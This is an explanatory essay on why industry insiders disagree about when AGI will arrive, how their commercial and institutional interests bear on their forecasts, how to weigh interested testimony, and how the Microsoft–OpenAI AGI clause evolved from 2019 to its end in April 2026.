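# Commercial and institutional incentives behind industry skepticism of near-term AGI

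## The disagreement over when AGI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. People who build and study AI disagree widely about when it will arrive. In late 2026, some saw a substantial chance that it would arrive in 2027, others expected it around the middle of the century, and a few prominent researchers believed that the industry's main method cannot produce it. An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Near-term AGI means AGI within about five years. A skeptic in this debate is someone inside the industry who denies that AGI is near-term, whatever they think of AI's dangers.

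Most of the argument is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They mostly keep their models' parameters, or weights, private and sell access. Other companies release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can run and modify the model.

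### How the date depends on the definition

The charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify a level of human skill to beat or a price, and "most" could mean 51% of the work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the much stricter definition that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose for its 2026 survey. FRI's AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

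A system might write software, draft contracts and keep accounts better than ordinary employees but cost ten times as much. OpenAI could arguably call it AGI under its charter, while FRI's definition would rule it out. The charter is more demanding in one respect, since it does not exempt physical work, and a strict reader might wait for capable robots before calling any system AGI.

The wording of a question can move the predicted date by decades, even within one survey. AI Impacts, which has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016, collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead when machines could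 automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The survey team did not know why the gap was so large.

Differing definitions do not explain the whole disagreement. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, as he explained in a Wall Street Journal profile republished in India by Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His proposed test, described in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), is whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what people knew in 1901. Despite this high bar, Hassabis expects AGI about two decades earlier than FRI's median expert does.

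Companies also have their own reasons to care about the wording. Contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI have made rights and payments depend on AGI. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the company's 2018 charter did, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Forecasts in late 2026

FRI's figures come from a standing panel of computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. The panel began in June 2025, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

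In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Treating the experts' medians as one person's answers and multiplying them gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which leaves less than 20% for the next five years.

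The panel's forecasts may already be out of date. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

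The AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, stands near the other end, and its forecasts moved a long way during the year:

- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
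- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines.
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

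The main change between August and November was a METR report on Anthropic, released on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

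Others read the same report and changed their views less. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured the automation of AI research, which leaves open whether that automation would soon produce AI that outperforms experts at everything else.

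Executives' forecasts tend to be near the early end. Hassabis told interviewers in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested 2030 or a little sooner, and in October he said two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces these changes. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already given an estimate of two to three years at Davos in January 2025, which means by early 2028, though he was using a different definition.

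Some insiders now talk about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field, instead of AGI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said superintelligence was here, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that AI still cannot drive a car the way a 17-year-old learns to in about 20 hours.

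LeCun, the best-known skeptic, regards LLMs as a dead end. He left Meta for a startup, AMI Labs, to build an alternative called a world model, which learns to predict how an environment changes (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* at the end of November, he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

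### What current systems can do

A person can doubt near-term AGI without denying what AI already does. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Specialised AI forecasters also now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions about future events, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains, although they may still do worse on conditional questions such as "if this happens, how likely is that?"

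People who expect AGI soon also describe clear gaps in current models. Hassabis said in April 2026 that models do not update their underlying knowledge when given new information, lose track of information over long exchanges, and still make elementary reasoning mistakes.

Observers disagree about how much the gaps matter in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calls present capabilities impressive. But he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends predict, and that this difference is growing. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released any that is as detailed.

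### What insiders know and what they gain

Insiders' words carry weight in large part because that data is missing. When METR published its report on Anthropic, the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Mother Jones points out that METR's access depended on the company. Surveys of published researchers do not fill this gap. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts, which ran one such survey, thinks frontier-lab staff are probably under-represented in it, because the labs now publish less in the journals and conferences used to draw the sample.

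Insiders also have expertise. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins with AI, and LeCun holds the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Insiders' forecasts have had some value too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026 most forecasters expected too little progress, while company leaders expected only slightly too much.

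The same position gives insiders and their organisations something to gain in money, standing or policy if their audience believes them. A frontier lab that seems close to AGI can more easily attract investors and customers. A company with a rival method does better if people think that LLMs have reached a dead end. The Economist wrote of early forecasts that some of the grandest claims may come with "at least one eye on marketing", a line that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes in explaining why FRI's panel exists. The gain need not be commercial. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide.

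*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of what five kinds of forecasters expect, concludes that each group has different weaknesses.

The table lists eight speakers' statements beside what their organisations sell. François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, made his remark in 2024, so it may not be his present view. Afifi-Sabet reprinted it in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). Altman made his at an Amazon conference on 1 December, which Business Standard covered in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) discusses LeCun's company.

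| Speaker | Statement | What the organisation sells | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Superintelligence has arrived (Nov 2026) | Grok AI models | NDTV |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Superintelligence "is arriving" (Nov 2026) | Advertising on social networks; Meta also spends heavily on its own models | Anews |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress will speed up again in 2027; no date for AGI (Dec 2026) | ChatGPT and access to its models, including through Amazon's cloud | Business Standard |
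| Demis Hassabis, Alphabet | AGI in two to three years (Oct 2026) | Gemini models, advertising and cloud services; he also runs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI | Exame |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Two to three years, on his own definition (Jan 2025) | Claude models | Kanchwala |
| Ramez Naam, writer | AI's real-world work falls far short of forecasts of imminent superintelligence (Nov 2026) | A reader-supported newsletter | Naam |
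| François Chollet, ARC Prize | OpenAI set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years (2024) | Nothing comparable; the nonprofit runs AI benchmarks and prizes | Afifi-Sabet |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Training on text alone will never reach human level (Nov 2026) | World models for industry | IT之家, Constantin |

Most of these opinions, LeCun's as much as Altman's, would help the speaker's organisation if people believed them, but that does not make any of them false. A listener who ignores everyone with an interest ignores most of the people who have seen the unpublished evidence, and one who ignores only the skeptics, or only the optimists, has picked a side before looking at the arguments. The listener instead needs to give the word of interested speakers less weight, and to decide how much less for each of them.

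## Pinning down the claim before asking who gains from it

People use "AGI skepticism" for at least five claims, and a skeptic may gain a great deal if people believe one of them and nothing if they believe another. A listener therefore has to work out what the skeptic claimed before asking about the skeptic's interests.

| Claim | What it leaves open | Who could gain if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
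| AGI is many years off | Whether LLMs will get there eventually, and how dangerous AGI would be | A company that sells today's software and does not want to pay for a race |
| LLMs cannot reach AGI | Whether another method will reach it soon | A company with a rival method, or a researcher seeking grants for one |
| The term "AGI" is meaningless | How capable AI will become, and when | A company that owes money or rights to a partner once someone declares AGI |
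| The risk from AI is low | When AGI will arrive | A company that publishes its weights and cannot recall them |
| Regulation or a slowdown is wrong | Whether AGI is near | Any developer that would have to comply |

A person can hold one of these claims and reject the rest. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun and Hassabis separately said that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Yet Hassabis estimated at the time that AGI was five to ten years away. He thought researchers might soon find what LLMs were missing. Likewise, someone can oppose a slowdown because they think AGI is near and want their own country to build it first.

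The reasons behind a claim matter too. Two people may think AI poses little risk, one because he believes powerful systems are a long way off and the other because he expects them to be harmless. News that AGI was close should change only the first person's mind.

### The payoff question

Once the claim is clear, the listener can ask whether the speaker would be better or worse off if the audience believed the opposite. A startup with a rival to LLMs would suffer if LLMs reached AGI, whatever anyone had said beforehand. Its incentive to say they won't comes only from investors and customers acting on what they believe now.

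Who gains from a claim can depend on who believes it. The head of a frontier lab may gain if investors think AGI is close and lose if legislators think so. People who make the same claim can also have different interests in it. LeCun and Hassabis both doubt that LLMs alone will reach human-level intelligence. If investors came to believe that LLMs would, LeCun's startup would lose much of its appeal, while Hassabis's Gemini models would look more valuable. Hassabis's doubts are therefore harder to explain by self-interest. But they do him little harm, since Google DeepMind also does a lot of research beyond LLMs and its standing depends partly on that work.

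To answer the payoff question, a listener needs some facts about the speaker:

- Equity. Founders, directors and many employees own shares or options, and academics may too. LeCun's February 2026 paper on AGI gives New York University as his only affiliation. The biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, begins with his post as executive chairman of AMI Labs.
- Contracts. Some agreements change payments or rights when someone declares AGI, and a consultant's fees may depend on keeping a client happy.
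- Funding rounds. The date matters as well as the amount, because a founder who is raising money that month has more to gain from a bold statement than one who closed a round a year ago.
- Pending laws. A bill may cover only the largest models, so the listener should find out whether it would apply to the speaker's company or only to its competitors.
- Research grants. These can favour either side. A professor may need funders to think that LLMs are a dead end, and a safety researcher may need them to think that AGI is close.

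Some interests will not appear in any of these records. Researchers who remember earlier collapses in AI funding may worry that grand forecasts will embarrass the field again, and scientists who have publicly defended a position for years have reputations tied to it.

### What LeCun claimed on 4 July 2026

On 4 July 2026 LeCun wrote on X, "The G in AGI is nonsense". He was objecting to the word "general". He didn't mention a date, LLMs, danger or regulation, and his statement could be true even if AI overtook people at every job within a year.

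*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the February 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, gives the reasoning behind it. They argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is good only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily.

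They then require a definition of AGI to be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and find that the popular ones fail. An AI that could do anything computable would have to spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost none for each. A definition limited to what humans can do is not general. They argue that OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess because an evaluation would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks.

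In December 2025, Hassabis objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk agreed. They held that a brain with enough time, memory and data can learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since Hassabis is describing a brain without the limits that LeCun has in mind. Neither claim is about when AI will outperform people at their jobs.

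The paper proposes a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. This is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI. A listener who wants LeCun's forecast should ask him when he expects that kind of AI, because his dislike of the word "AGI" does not indicate a date.

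LeCun has made other skeptical claims. In December 2025 The Decoder quoted him calling predictions of AGI "in a year or two" delusional. This is a weak claim about timing, since someone who expects AGI in four years could agree with it. He also said that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate, which is a claim about risk. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

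LeCun has a strong stake in the claim that LLMs are insufficient, but only a slight one in the claim that human intelligence is not general. AMI Labs exists to build world models, and it would struggle to justify itself to investors who thought LLMs were sufficient. If the same investors decided that human intelligence is general, the company could keep its research plan and describe it as a route to AGI.

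It is not zero, because the paper connects the new goal with a method. Its last numbered position is that superhuman adaptable intelligence "points toward" world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of its data without human labels. The paper also states that the goal does not require any particular architecture. A reader can accept everything it says about the word "general" and still ask for separate evidence that world models are the way forward.

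LeCun's objection to the term AGI is also older than his company. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk he gave in Paris while he still worked at Meta. He said that his colleagues there disliked the term because human intelligence is quite specialised, and that they spoke of "advanced machine intelligence" instead. AMI Labs is now named after that phrase, which gives him a new reason to keep using it, but the startup cannot be why he adopted it. In 2007, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter also called human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the standard, and they have no evident stake in world models.

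### How a belief and an interest come to match

Asking who gains from a claim can show that the speaker benefits from it, but not how he came to make it. That could have happened in at least four ways.

The belief may have led him to the job. A researcher who concludes that LLMs are a dead end has a good reason to leave a company that depends on them and start another. In that case, his opinion deserves about as much weight as it did before he left. But he now has more to lose by changing his mind, so his later statements are somewhat less informative than his earlier ones.

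An expert's job may change what he believes. In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a witness who regularly testifies for the defence in one kind of lawsuit. The witness needs to testify strongly in the current trial because future work depends on it. Goldman argues that such interests can make even sincere opinions less accurate, so asking whether the witness is honest would not reveal the problem.

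Or the job may have changed what an executive says but not what he believes. He might privately think AGI is 15 years away but tell investors that it is "closer than people think". He might also say nothing false but leave out his doubts. His private statements and decisions may then be a better guide to his views than his interviews.

Finally, other people may have chosen him because of what he already believed. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by industrial selection* uses the history of medicine and a formal model to show that industry funding can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it, provided only that researchers use different methods and the community rewards success. According to Zócalo Public Square, some methods are more likely to produce results that suit a company, and the company funds the scientists who already use them. Investors, conference organisers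 and journalists can select AI experts in the same way. A panel might be lopsided even if every speaker is sincere. Giving each speaker less weight would not fix that, and the listener would have to find out what the people who were not invited think.

The same data can fit several of these explanations. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have picked sympathetic researchers, or the researchers may have interpreted unclear results generously. The companies may also have paid for studies only of drugs that already looked promising, in which case part of the gap would reflect better drugs.

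### Why a motive does not refute an argument

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by its content. In 1941 C. S. Lewis named one version of it "Bulverism", after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis complained that people assume their opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to be wrong. If a man says he has a lot of money in the bank, Lewis argued, studying his psychology will not settle whether this is wishful thinking. Somebody has to add up the figures. If the total is less than he said, his wishes may help explain the error.

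A listener can check at least one of LeCun's arguments against LLMs without knowing anything about his finances, including any stake in AMI Labs. An LLM writes its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces in a row are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error, that is about 37% after 100 pieces and under 1% after 500. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects one. The second assumption does not have to hold. A system that writes software, for example, can run its code, detect that it fails and fix the mistake.

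Lewis's advice works when the listener has the accounts, but often he does not. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic, for example, had to take part of its conclusion on trust. *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2016) explains why the speaker's interest matters in such cases. An ad hominem argument responds to the speaker instead of to what he said, and the circumstantial kind points to his interests. Bondy observes that speakers often ask an audience to accept a premise on their word. If the speaker has something to gain and the audience has no other evidence, it can reasonably withhold belief in that premise. His example of an irrelevant attack is dismissing Donald Trump's argument for torture because Trump is "kind of a jerk", which has no bearing on whether torture works, even if it is true.

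The philosopher Douglas Walton similarly held that personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue, according to Scientific American. Hitchcock goes further in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denying that people generally make the mistake textbooks describe. He cites a climate scientist who showed an audience a slide stating that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock suggested that the point was to warn people to examine the criticism carefully, the scientist replied, "Exactly!" Hitchcock agrees that it would be a mistake to treat the bias as proof that the critics were wrong.

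Such a warning can still have too much influence. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to someone who recognises that it is irrelevant. A reader who can check an argument should therefore probably do so before looking up who pays its author. The reverse order is tempting because, as Goldman notes, an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a layperson to discover. He thinks past record may be the best guide to which expert to trust, but it is usually harder to find.

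### A paid skeptic with a proof that anyone can check

Suppose a company that builds world models pays a mathematician to prove that LLMs of a certain design cannot solve a certain class of planning problems. She will receive a bonus if she succeeds. She writes the proof in Lean, and a computer checks and accepts every step.

Even if a mathematician has a very strong interest in proving a theorem for the company that hired her, that interest doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. If the company had hired 20 mathematicians and 19 had failed, the one successful proof would be just as sound. But if the company had run 20 experiments and published only the one that favoured it, that result might easily be luck.

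The case would be less clear if she had written 200 pages that only a few specialists could follow. Bondy doubts that an ad hominem argument can ever be a legitimate objection to the step from premises to conclusion, but Goldman points out that laypeople often cannot judge how well an expert's evidence supports her conclusion. Lean removes most of the need to trust the mathematician, whereas a layperson who could not judge the 200 pages would be relying on her word that each step followed, so her bonus would be relevant until independent specialists had checked the proof.

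A proof checked in Lean does not make the mathematician's bonus irrelevant. The company's press release might announce that "LLMs can never plan", even though the theorem covers only models with a fixed memory and no access to other software. Somebody has to judge whether the models that companies sell fit that description, and whether the planning problems matter for AGI. Lean cannot check either point. If the mathematician gives evidence for her answers, the listener can examine it, but if she only offers assurances, her bonus is a reason to give them less weight.

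The paper that LeCun co-wrote contains an argument of this kind. Goldfeder and colleagues use the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, to argue that specialised AI will generally beat AI that tries to do everything. The theorem holds that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. Any mathematician can check it, but the conclusion about specialised AI also depends on how much the tasks people care about have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. How often they do is an empirical question, and a reader who accepts the paper's judgement on it without seeing evidence is trusting the people who wrote it. LeCun's stake in AMI Labs is relevant to that judgement, but not to the theorem.

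## Contracts whose terms depend on AGI

An AGI clause is a contract term under which rights or payments change once someone declares or verifies AGI. The best-known one was part of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and lasted in some form from 2019 until April 2026. During those years, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI reached AGI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly dismissed the idea of announcing such a milestone.

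Microsoft's interest is easier to document than most because Microsoft and OpenAI published summaries of their terms, journalists learned some of the details, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies brought internal documents into court. The companies renegotiated several times, and Microsoft's interest changed each time.

| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose | Who gained from "not yet" |
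|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The companies did not say | The chance to license OpenAI's later technology | Microsoft, slightly |
| 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board, reportedly subject to a profit threshold of about $100 billion | Its licence and other commercial terms, as they applied to AGI | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, but an expert panel had to agree | Revenue-share payments, exclusive rights and access to research methods | Microsoft, though it also owned about 27% of OpenAI |
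| April 2026 | Nobody needed to | Nothing that the companies announced | Neither company, under the announced terms |

### The 2019 licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed large sums for computing power but thought that building a product to pay for it would change the company's focus. It chose instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It did not say who would decide when a technology stopped being pre-AGI.

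The AGI boundary mattered less at this stage than later. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology. OpenAI could therefore have withheld a powerful system from Microsoft without calling it AGI. Microsoft then had more to lose as it acquired further rights, including an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020.

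Brockman also described AGI differently from OpenAI's charter. In his announcement, AGI would master fields of study "to the world-expert level" and know more fields than any one human, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that was expert in chemistry, law and music but could not do physical work might fit his description but not the charter's. Lawyers would have struggled to settle a contract dispute using either definition.

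### The nonprofit board and the $100 billion threshold

By November 2023, OpenAI had stated on its website that the six directors of its controlling nonprofit would determine when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the resulting system, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had suggested that people should have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit than in technology from Meta. Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee, then drew attention on X to the power that nonprofit control gave the directors over Microsoft's access to AGI.

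Most of those directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups. They would not have gained personally by declaring AGI early or by putting it off. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to leaving the decision to a board. But he thought a "big dispute" was possible, since Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

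OpenAI and Microsoft also had a private definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the usual requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, so a system would have had to meet both.

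The way OpenAI raised money helps explain the number. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, expected lower multiples for later investors, and promised anything above the caps to the nonprofit. The sum of the caps is the most that investors could ever receive. If OpenAI's systems could earn that much, the company could pay its investors in full, and the nonprofit would be entitled to the rest. Under the reported definition, Microsoft's rights would therefore end once it could expect its full return.

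The $100 billion profit definition was a poor test of intelligence. A highly capable system might never have earned that much if several competitors had matched it and driven prices down, and advertising might have earned it for a system that was merely popular. The definition also required only the ability to generate the profits, which OpenAI and Microsoft could have estimated very differently. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If Microsoft had insisted on actual profits, the definition would not have been met for many years, however capable the models were.

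Still, the $100 billion figure was specific, and OpenAI's public measures of progress did not supply a better number. Fortune (2024) observed that it was unclear where superintelligence would fit on the five-level scale OpenAI was using by July 2024, and that Google DeepMind had published a very different scale.

Reports conflict on how well Microsoft was protected against an early AGI declaration. Fortune (2025) wrote that before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which observers saw as possible leverage, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. The contract may have left the decision to OpenAI's board but limited what the board could properly decide. Windows Central suggested that Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for bad faith over an early declaration. A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed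 by 2030, AGI or not. If that was correct, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration than OpenAI's website implied.

The Musk trial, held in Oakland in spring 2026, showed how Microsoft had valued the partnership. In January 2023 Smith sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. According to the technology news site GeekWire, a footnote added a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

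The $92 billion is close to the reported AGI threshold, so most of the profits that defined AGI may have been Microsoft's. However, the two figures come from different documents and may not count the same things. If the threshold also rose by 20% a year, OpenAI would have needed more profit to reach it the longer it took.

Nadella saw the danger of depending on OpenAI well before he spoke about AGI in public. In an April 2022 email, which Musk's lawyer presented at the trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and that he had wanted to make sure Microsoft had access to the results; the AGI clause threatened that access.

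### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms as part of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel could not act first, so Microsoft's rights were safe unless OpenAI declared AGI and the panel verified it.

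OpenAI (2025) listed what would still change on verification:

- The revenue-share agreement would end.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud would lose its exclusivity over OpenAI's APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses the models.
- Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless 2030 came first.

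Microsoft's licence to the models and products themselves would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. This largely removed the main risk Microsoft had faced under the earlier terms, which was losing the technology altogether. Microsoft also received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, it supported OpenAI's restructuring, gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

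Under the new contract, Microsoft could also "now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other partners, which implies that the previous contract had restricted it from doing so. This bears on Microsoft's earlier statements, because a company that is not allowed to build AGI itself has little reason to tell its customers they need it.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not specified the panel's members, its criteria or even the definition of AGI. It also reported that Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition or a timeline.

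In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not give the definition. The October restructuring had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, and OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now own the same conventional stock. A definition based on investors' maximum profits would therefore have referred to a maximum that no longer existed. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had fixed the profit figure at $100 billion or replaced the test.

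### What a year's delay was worth

Under the October terms OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly 20% of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported. The price of a year's delay was therefore about

0.20 × $20 billion = $4 billion,

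or roughly $330 million a month. Each month in which OpenAI did not declare AGI, or the panel did not confirm it, was worth about that much to Microsoft and cost OpenAI the same amount.

Microsoft's net gain was smaller because it owned 27% of OpenAI, which was making the payments. If every dollar OpenAI kept had added a dollar to the value of its shares, Microsoft would have recovered about $1.1 billion of the $4 billion and lost about $2.9 billion. Microsoft was also paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. If verification had ended those payments too, Microsoft would have lost even less. However, OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly, so its payments would have increased with each further year, and the $4 billion excludes any value from Microsoft's exclusive rights. The companies had also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period, so Microsoft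 would have received the money later than this estimate implies.

Microsoft's $135 billion stake in OpenAI also gave it a reason to avoid casting doubt on AGI. The $4 billion it would gain from a year's delay was about 3% of that stake, so it would have lost as much on paper if its executives' skeptical remarks had persuaded investors to value OpenAI 3% lower. From October 2025, its best outcome was for investors to believe that AGI was close while the panel had not yet verified it. An executive serving only that interest would have praised OpenAI's progress and quibbled over the definition of AGI, rather than saying AGI was decades away.

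### The end of the clause in April 2026

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, now subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

The immediate cause had little to do with AGI. According to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would breach the existing Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence but stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, which was the main news in the Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026). OpenAI can now sell through any cloud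 provider but can no longer end its payments early by reaching AGI.

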